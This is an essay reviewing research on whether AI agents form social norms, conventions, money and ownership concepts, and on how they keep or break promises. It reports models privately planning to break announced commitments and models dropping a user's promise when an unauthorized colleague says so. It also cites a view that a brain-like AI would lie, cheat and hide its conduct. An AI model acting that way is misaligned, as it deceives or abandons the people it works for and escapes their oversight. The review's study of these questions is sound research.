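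The agents trained from scratch show how much the language models gain from human text. Each agent practiced a single rule for a million turns, using reinforcement learning. Without penalties, the agents nearly always completed the errand in the café but usually broke the rule. With penalties, they waited on more than half their turns, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing but wait. They had learned that moving was dangerous but had seldom learned which moves to avoid. Claude Opus 5 did far better after only 200 turns. But training on text is not sufficient, since the smaller language models did worse than the agents trained from scratch.

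Further training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other customers' moves were permitted. Its success rate on rules it had not seen in training rose from 0 to 13.7 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Even a perfect score would show only that the newcomer conforms to the rule. It cannot object when another customer breaks the rule, and it faces a penalty for breaking the rule itself. Köster's agents, by contrast, could punish one another for eating taboo berries.

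### Groups that make their own conventions

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, let groups of language models settle on a convention themselves, whereas in the café the researchers chose the rule. Agents met in pairs, and each tried to choose the same name as its partner. Each agent remembered its own earlier rounds but could not see what the rest of the group did. The agents faced the same problem as Lewis's two drivers, but with more options and a change of partner each round.

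The groups came to share a single name without any central direction. They could also favor some names over others even when agents tested alone showed no preference, so testing one model does not always predict what a group will do. A minority that always used a different name could overturn an established convention. In similar experiments with people, the minority had to make up about a quarter of the group.

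An agent in this game changes the name it chooses because the old one failed to match. Nobody reproaches it for choosing differently, and it has no reason to care whether two other agents match. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models can develop a convention, but not that they treat it as binding.

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) recorded what agents did and asked them what they expected. Twelve agents played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent had 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. An agent got back 0.4 tokens for each one it contributed, but if all four contributed everything, each would end the round with 16.

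After each round, every agent privately reported how much it thought others typically gave and how much it thought was socially acceptable to give. Agreement on both grew over time, but agents agreed more about what was typical. When they could discuss the game, the spread of their answers fell from 0.85 to 0.10 tokens for typical giving and from 1.01 to 0.32 for acceptable giving. Agents that had given less than they called acceptable tended to give more in the next round.

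This is some evidence of a shared standard, since agents that were only copying each other would not need a separate idea of what is acceptable. But the experiment partly created what it measured. The prompts included each agent's own earlier answers, and asking the questions in itself raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. The prompts also told agents to rate one another, so their disapproval of those that gave little was not spontaneous. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that the reports are not direct evidence of what a model represents internally. The main results come from GPT-4o mini and three small open models, all much weaker than the models in the café.

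In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents harvest a shared resource that can run out. Each agent proposes a norm in its own words, and everyone votes on which norm will apply in the next round. Agents can then give up some of their own payoff to punish those they judge to have broken it. Models differed in how well they kept cooperation going. The norm has standing because the group voted for it, which is about as close as these experiments come to collective acceptance. But the program supplied the rule that votes decide, so the agents never had to accept that rule themselves. By contrast, the three-year-olds who refused to enforce a game rule after one player dissented had their own view of how much agreement a rule needs.

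### Why didn't the IOUs become money?

Imas and Krishnan gave language models a trading problem in a blog post about whether economies of AI agents will need money. Each agent starts with one good and wants a different one. It can take one action per round and succeeds if it ends up with the good it wants.

Barter worked for very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded. This is unsurprising, because if 12 agents each want one of the other 11 goods at random, there is only a 1 in 11 chance that the owner of the good an agent wants also wants that agent's good. A central planner helped slightly.

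The experimenters then let the agents issue IOUs. This introduced debt, which the 1990 money simulation had left out. An IOU for apples could have become money if agents who did not want apples had accepted it to pass on. The agents did not do this, although the models' replies in conversation described it as sensible. When the experimenters set up an exchange with a common currency, every trade succeeded.

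The setup explains at least part of the failure, so the result doesn't establish that the models could talk about money but not apply the idea. Each agent's goal was to get only one thing, and once it had that, it had no further use for an IOU. An agent that accepted one near the end of the game risked being left with it. The 1990 agents had no knowledge of money, but they needed to consume repeatedly and had 1,000 rounds to learn what others would accept.

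An agent can also know that money is useful without knowing which IOU will become money. With 12 agents there could be 12 kinds of IOU, and an agent gains nothing by being the only one to accept apple IOUs from people who have no apples. Refusing them is an equilibrium, just as accepting them would be. The agents understood why they should all settle on one IOU but had no way of finding out which one the others would choose.

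A fairer test would let the agents' wants recur for hundreds of rounds and show the agents which IOUs others had accepted. Ashery's agents converged on a name with little more information than that. If language models still failed to develop a currency, that would be much better evidence that they cannot use their knowledge of money. Imas and Krishnan call their agents state of the art but do not name the models, so it is also unclear whether newer ones would do better.

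The success of the exchange shows only that models can use money when somebody provides it. The exchange matched buyers with sellers at fixed prices, so the agents did not have to work out what to accept or what it was worth.

### Do models keep promises?

An IOU is also a promise, and taking one makes sense only if the issuer is likely to pay. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in games where players announce a move and then choose one in private. In 56.6 percent of cases, the models made a different move from the one they had announced, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

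But the experimenters assigned these announcements to the models and attached no penalty to departing from them. Scanlon, Searle and Rawls disagree about why promises bind, but none of them would say that a player is bound by an announcement someone else made for him. The models' responses may lack references to promise-breaking simply because the models did not classify the announcements as promises.

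*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, had agents state a private plan and then write their own announcements. Groups of five played each game for ten rounds. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 in a game that rewards matching the others' effort, to 98.6 percent, for Llama 4 Maverick in a game about whether to go to a crowded bar. In the cases with the highest rates, agents had usually stated in their private plans that they would break their word.

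A high rate of broken promises did not always mean that agents were cheating each other. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive dish at the others' expense. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word in 97 percent of cases and ordered the expensive dish. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke theirs in 98 percent, but they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left them all better off. A partner who noticed this could learn that "expensive" meant "cheap". Claude Opus 4.6 agents always broke their word in the first round of this game, but in only 6 percent of cases in the second.

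When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. This led to differences in earnings that appeared in the first round and remained after ten rounds. Although the models had all learned from human text, they did not share a convention about how to treat announcements.

A promise can also fail because the speaker is unable to keep it. Searle held that to promise properly, a speaker must be able to do what they promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to agents that promise things their software does not allow. For example, a chatbot might offer to send a reminder tomorrow when it has no way of starting a conversation.

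### Who can let you off?

Keeping a promise also requires knowing when it has ended. If an assistant promises Alice to book a room, Alice can release it from the promise, but a colleague ordinarily cannot. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this in a simulated workplace chat. In the transcript, the assistant had already promised to book the room once the agenda was final. Somebody then canceled the request, and later the agenda became final.

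Small models often carried out promises that no longer held. In 69 percent of runs, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged that Alice had canceled the room booking it had promised her, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. Larger models almost never did this, but they let almost anyone cancel the booking. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 percent of runs when one of Alice's colleagues told it to, and in every run when her manager did.

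Obeying the manager may be reasonable, since companies differ in what managers may cancel. Wei and colleagues counted it as an error only if the company had a policy against it. The colleague's case is clearer, because the ordinary idea of a promise is that Alice can release the assistant and a bystander cannot. That idea must have appeared many times in the models' training data. When the researchers added a short reminder that a promise belongs to the person who received it, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped promises on the word of an unauthorized colleague or bot in 7 percent of runs instead of 28 percent. Both percentages include responses to hints as well as to direct cancellations.

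GPT-5.6 Sol also improved greatly when told the rule in the café, but it could not have known that rule beforehand. GPT-6.1 Sol needed a reminder of something it had almost certainly learned in training. A model can therefore know a concept and still fail to apply it when a colleague says something that sounds like an instruction.

Keeping records solved only part of the problem. Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a ledger for recording their promises and any changes to them. Four of the five then almost never carried out a promise after a valid release. But without a policy on who could cancel, they often recorded a bystander's cancellation as a valid release, and dropped more promises than they had without the ledger. With both the ledger and the policy, GPT-6 Luna handled 83 percent of cases correctly, compared with 49 percent with the policy alone.

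## What would a human-like learner need to form these concepts?

A human-like learner is a hypothetical AI that learns by algorithms like those of the human brain but may lack human drives or a human upbringing. Unlike a language model, it would not start with human text, so it would have to form ideas such as "owner" and "forbidden" from its own experience. Children have at least four things that help them do this: they can consider rules as explanations of what people do, they have social drives, they live in a community, and they learn a language. Designers could give an AI some of these without the others, so it matters what each one contributes.

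### Five people avoid a path

A learner can conclude that a rule exists only if a rule is among the explanations it considers. Suppose a newcomer to a village notices a path across a meadow and gives a probability of 0.1 to the idea that a rule forbids using it. If there is such a rule, each villager will avoid the path with probability 0.95. If there isn't, each will avoid it with probability 0.5, because the path is convenient only for some errands. Five villagers then pass by, and all of them avoid it. The chance of this is 0.95⁵, or 0.774, if the rule exists, and 0.5⁵, or 0.031, if it does not. Bayes' rule weights each figure by how likely the newcomer thought that explanation was to begin with:

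0.1 × 0.774 / (0.1 × 0.774 + 0.9 × 0.031) ≈ 0.73

The conclusion depends on what people would have done anyway. If the path were so muddy that each villager would avoid it nine times out of ten even without a rule, the probability would rise only to 0.13. The conclusion also assumes that the same rule applies to everyone, since otherwise the behavior of five villagers would be evidence about five separate habits.

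A learner with no notion of a rule gives the rule a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Such a learner can still count the villagers who avoid the path. After five have avoided it, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating frequencies, gives a 6 in 7 chance, or 0.86, that the sixth will too. The newcomer's estimate is 0.83. The two learners predict almost the same behavior, but only the newcomer has found a reason to stay off the path herself.

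In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built artificial agents that reason in this way. The agents pick apples in a simulated world with visibly marked territories and a river that gets polluted. Each agent tries to collect apples for itself but assumes that the others may be following a shared set of norms. It weighs 68 candidate norms. One forbids entering a spot with apples in someone else's territory. Another requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent polluted.

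A new agent watched three experienced agents who followed five of these norms, and it learned most of them within 300 steps. Agents that learn norms by trial and error have needed millions of steps. But the new agent never became confident that farmers had to pay cleaners. A farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the new agent took these failures as a sign that the norm did not exist.

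The new agent also accepted many norms that did not exist. On average it found 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real, or about four true ones and nine false ones. For example, the cleaners never let the river become more than 55 percent polluted, so the agents never moved around when pollution was above that level. The new agent concluded that moving was forbidden then.

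Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents the idea of a norm and the vocabulary for stating norms, including "foreign territory". The agents worked out which rules mentioned foreign territory but did not have to form that concept.

Psychologists disagree about where people get the idea of a norm. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a common view that humans have a package of mechanisms for detecting rules, following them and punishing those who break them. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes argues that people inherit such mechanisms from their culture, not their genes. If the common view is right, designers may have to build the idea of a rule into a human-like learner, but if Heyes is right, they would have to give the learner something like an upbringing.

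### "Don't, that's Casey's!"

People can also teach rules directly. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug belongs to Casey and that it must not pick the mug up for that reason. Their own robot stores these separately, as a probable link between a person and an object, a permission for one object, and a general rule such as "do not throw away anything that has an owner". It estimates who owns other objects from their position, their color and who handled them recently.

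The robot can also infer an owner from a prohibition. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.3 to a mug having an owner, and someone then stops it from throwing the mug away. If one in five ownerless mugs is off limits for some other reason, the probability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.68. Four- and five-year-olds also infer owners from prohibitions.

In a simulation, the robot had to throw away 20 blocks, except any protected by rules it did not yet know. After each mistake, it was told whether the action was allowed and, if ownership mattered, who owned the block. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, while a robot that assumed everything was allowed made 15. When the task was to collect the blocks, the averages were 6.3 and 8.75.

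In a video demonstration, one user stopped the robot from throwing away a red object by saying that the object was his, and the robot then left his other red objects alone too. When a second user told it to throw away one of the first user's objects, it refused. But when the second user claimed that the object was exclusively his own, the robot threw it away. The robot had learned some of what follows from ownership, but it treated anyone who claimed an object as its owner.

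Tan and colleagues also gave the robot the relation "owned by" in advance. The robot could learn norms only about its own actions, so it could not detect a violation when one person took another's mug.

### What would social drives add?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Asterisk), divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem (*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, 2024). The Learning Subsystem, mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, builds a person's understanding of the world from scratch. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. These circuits make pain bad and eating when hungry good, much as a programmer chooses what to reward in reinforcement learning.

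If the learning part of the brain starts from scratch, its concepts have no labels that genes could refer to. Genes can build a crude detector for the skittering shapes of spiders, but owners have no distinctive appearance, so it is hard to see how genes could attach a reward to respecting them. On Byrnes's view, children probably do not inherit a principle such as "makers own what they make". Their drives can still affect what they learn, for example by drawing their attention to faces and voices. A learner without such drives might pay no more attention to people's quarrels than to the weather.

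In *Social drives 1* (2025) and a companion post, Byrnes describes two rewards that he thinks matter most for morality. Sympathy Reward makes us feel good when people we like or admire seem happy, and bad when they seem to suffer. Approval Reward makes us feel good when such people think well of us. Both can work through imagination alone, so a person can enjoy imagined approval with no one else present. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval leads people to follow the norms of those they admire, and to criticize others who break those norms.

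Wanting approval could explain both why a three-year-old defends a stranger's hat and why she corrects a puppet that plays the made-up game of daxing wrong, where sympathy isn't involved. But protesting wins approval only where people already see it as a sign that someone cares about the rule, so approval seems to explain why enforcement continues better than how it starts. Byrnes suggests that enforcement starts with ordinary anger at people who make our lives worse, and that onlookers then learn what anger reveals about a person's values.

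He is confident about the division between learning and steering, but calls his specific accounts of social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. He has proposed roughly where in the brain the circuits might be, but their exact location is still unknown.

### Knowing a norm and caring about it

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan represent an agent's aversion to breaking norms as a number separate from its beliefs. Suppose the newcomer's aversion is 5 and using the path would save her time worth 3. She thinks there is a 0.73 chance that the rule exists, so her expected loss from breaking it is about 3.7. That is more than the time is worth, so she stays off the path. Another newcomer with the same beliefs but an aversion of zero takes the path, and better evidence about the rule would not change his choice.

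Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan consider motivation a smaller problem for machines than for people, since designers can often make machines want to comply. Byrnes is much less hopeful about brain-like AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he assumes that such an AI would start out indifferent to human welfare and norms, and would lie and cheat to get what it wanted. It would still have to know the norms well, as a counterfeiter does, to hide what it had done.

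Even an agent that incurs a large penalty for breaking norms does not necessarily treat them as binding, because the penalty applies only to its own conduct and these agents had no way to protest when others broke a norm.

Copying human drives into an AI might not make it behave like a person either, because humans with these drives have also grown up in human bodies and cultures, and at human speed. Byrnes is also unsure whether people would keep following norms if they could never be caught. He says that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable AI might know that nobody could catch it. But people also take pride in living up to the standards of Jesus or even a cartoon character, who cannot catch them in the ordinary way. The children who left an absent partner's things alone may have felt such pride.

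### What would a community and its language add?

A learner who lives in the village can test whether there is a rule by stepping onto the path. Suppose that a trespasser hears a complaint 60 percent of the time if there is a rule, and 2 percent of the time if there is not. If someone complains, the probability the learner assigns to a rule rises from 0.73 to 0.99. If nobody does, it falls to 0.53. One test can therefore teach her more than watching several more people walk around the meadow. Language models in Li and colleagues' café also learned mostly from being sanctioned themselves.

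Members of a community also help make its norms. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put together three agents that started with no norms. Each tried out possible norms, and the others took its behavior as evidence. Without punishment or discussion, the group came to agree on some norms, many of which served no purpose.

The agents had created the norms but reasoned as if they were discovering them, because each assumed that the others already knew them. They resembled Piaget's young marble players, who thought the rules came from their fathers or from God. To understand acceptance, an agent would also need to consider that a norm might exist only because the agents believe in it.

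Norms can also die out if newcomers see too little of them. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones, a ban on picking too many apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. New agents did not reliably learn obligations that applied to a single role, such as cleaning the river, even when each agent lived for 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from.

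Language can tell a newcomer things that may take a long time to learn by watching. A villager can say that the path is closed because the council decided so, and that the council could reopen it. A newcomer who only watched might go years without seeing the council change its mind. Even if language supplied no new concepts, it would therefore make it much easier to learn what a rule depends on.

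But listeners also have to know what speakers leave out. Tan and colleagues note that "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but almost never means "Don't touch anyone's stuff!" Their robot therefore narrows a rule that conflicts with earlier examples but does not widen it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could give a learner initial expectations about which norms are likely, before it has seen anyone act, but the learner would then no longer be working the norms out from its own experience.

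### Are institutions natural concepts?

A learner with all four ingredients might still divide the world up differently from people. But the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds will tend to form many of the same concepts. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he says that abstraction depends mostly on how the world is structured. On this view, evolution or training would select minds whose internal organization reflects that structure.

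Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this idea precise. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, but may use different concepts to do so. Alice can be sure that her concept is something one could work out from Bob's, whatever his are, only if it meets two conditions:

- **Redundancy:** either set of observations is enough by itself to determine it.
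- **Mediation:** once you know it, neither set tells you anything more about the other.

For example, separate parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can find the temperature from any part. Once you know it, learning the detailed state of one part doesn't help you predict the state of another. Whatever Bob uses to explain what the parts have in common must therefore include the temperature.

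Ownership can come close to meeting these conditions, and the theorem allows for small departures from them. Suppose a field is equally likely to belong to Ann or Ben, and each neighbor who wants to cross it asks the right person for permission 95 percent of the time. A single request identifies the owner with 95 percent certainty, and a few more from the same neighbor make the owner's identity almost certain. If the neighbors make their mistakes independently, the owner's identity also accounts for everything their requests have in common.

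An institution's dependence on acceptance may even help a learner form the concept. Different people can each tell who has a status from the fences, deeds and gossip that mark it. And for any one newcomer, what the community accepts is a fact about the world.

But the neighbors' behavior shows only who they think the owner is, and they can be wrong, as they were about the murderer in Barry Smith's example.

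The theorem also does not guarantee that Bob has a concept like Alice's. The proof allows that he might just remember everything the neighbors on one side of the field did. Someone could work out from his memories that Ann owns the field, but Bob might never have done so. The theorem concerns who owns this field, and Bob could know that without knowing that an owner may sell it.

Which concepts are useful also depends on what a learner wants to know. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) argues that an abstraction is good or bad only relative to the questions it is used to answer. For example, a learner that only wants to avoid trouble needs to know whom to fear, but it doesn't need to know who will inherit a field.

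Some institutional concepts may also depend on untidy ideas people have about themselves. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that it is very hard to find a principled line between giving people advice and manipulating them. People need a line like this to tell a gift from a swindle. A learner could know who holds a watch and who wants it, yet disagree with us about whether its owner gave it away freely.

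### Looking for "owner" inside a model

A learner that predicts almost perfectly who will be punished for taking what may have formed the concept of an owner, or it may know only which things are dangerous to take. Researchers could tell the difference by testing it on cases in which ownership doesn't predict punishment, such as a theft that no one will punish.

| Situation | If it tracks only punishment | If it tracks ownership |
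|---|---|---|
| The police are on strike and Ann is away | Ann's bicycle is free to take | The bicycle is still Ann's |
| A bully hits anyone who sits on a public bench | The bench is like the bully's bicycle | The bench is not the bully's |
| Ann lends Ben her bicycle | Ben can ride it safely, so it is like his own | Ben may ride it but not sell it |

A learner could still pass such tests by memorizing enough cases, so researchers would also want to look inside it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a formal criterion for when a simple causal model correctly describes what happens inside a neural network. Researchers match each variable in the simple model to part of the network. They then change that part and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts.

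To test whether part of a neural network represents who owns something, researchers could give the network two stories that differ only in whether Ann or Ben owns a field. While the network processes Ann's story, they would replace that part's activity with its activity from Ben's story. If the part represents the owner, the network should now predict that Ben may lend or sell the field, that he will object to trespassers and that his children will inherit it. If only its predictions about punishment change, the part probably represents danger.

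This would be better evidence than training a separate program to read the owner's name from the network's activity, because such a program might succeed even if the network never used the information, just as someone else could work out the owner from Bob's memories.

Researchers could test for an understanding of acceptance in a similar way. They would look for a part of the network that represents whether the village recognizes private fields, then switch it from yes to no. If the network understood acceptance, the part for "owner" should change too, while its record of who cleared and bought the field stayed the same. If it reasoned like a typical five-year-old, it would still treat the field as Ann's.

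Failing to find an "owner" part would prove less, because a network could follow the separate rules about land without one, as Hindriks and Guala's argument about the word implies. Researchers could also mistakenly conclude that they had found one if they tried enough combinations of neurons, so they would need to choose the part using some stories and test it on others.

### If agents could be copied

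An artificial learner might divide up social life differently because its situation differs from ours. Gurney and Morstatter point out in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) that every economic institution we know developed among humans, who cannot copy themselves or their skills. When someone hires a human contractor, the same person normally has the skill, owes the work and receives the payment. With artificial agents, the skill, the obligation and the payment could belong to different parties.

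A simulation illustrates this: 16 agents have their planning skill copied, and the originals and copies complete 64 tasks. Under one institution, each copy is a new supplier who does the work and gets paid. Under another, the original owner licenses the copied skill and receives the payment, while a temporary worker with no account does each task and disappears. Under a third, a copy becomes a successor to the original, and the whole family of copies shares a single duty, which any member can fulfil. The work is identical in all three cases, down to the routes and completion times, but ownership, duties and payments differ.

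A learner that watched only the work could not tell which of the three institutions it was seeing. It would need to see the accounts, or what happened when an agent failed to do a task. No agent failed in this simulation, so the simulation shows that the three institutions are possible but not that they would work well. Gurney and Morstatter allow that a careful search might keep finding familiar human institutions, which would suggest that those institutions do not depend only on human limitations.

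A learner raised among agents like these might have no single concept that matches "owner" or "promiser". If it promised to deliver flour on Friday and was copied on Thursday, it might think that the original and the copy each owed a full delivery, that only the original did, or that the two shared one debt. People have never had to settle this, so the learner could know everything about how they keep promises and still not know which answer was right.
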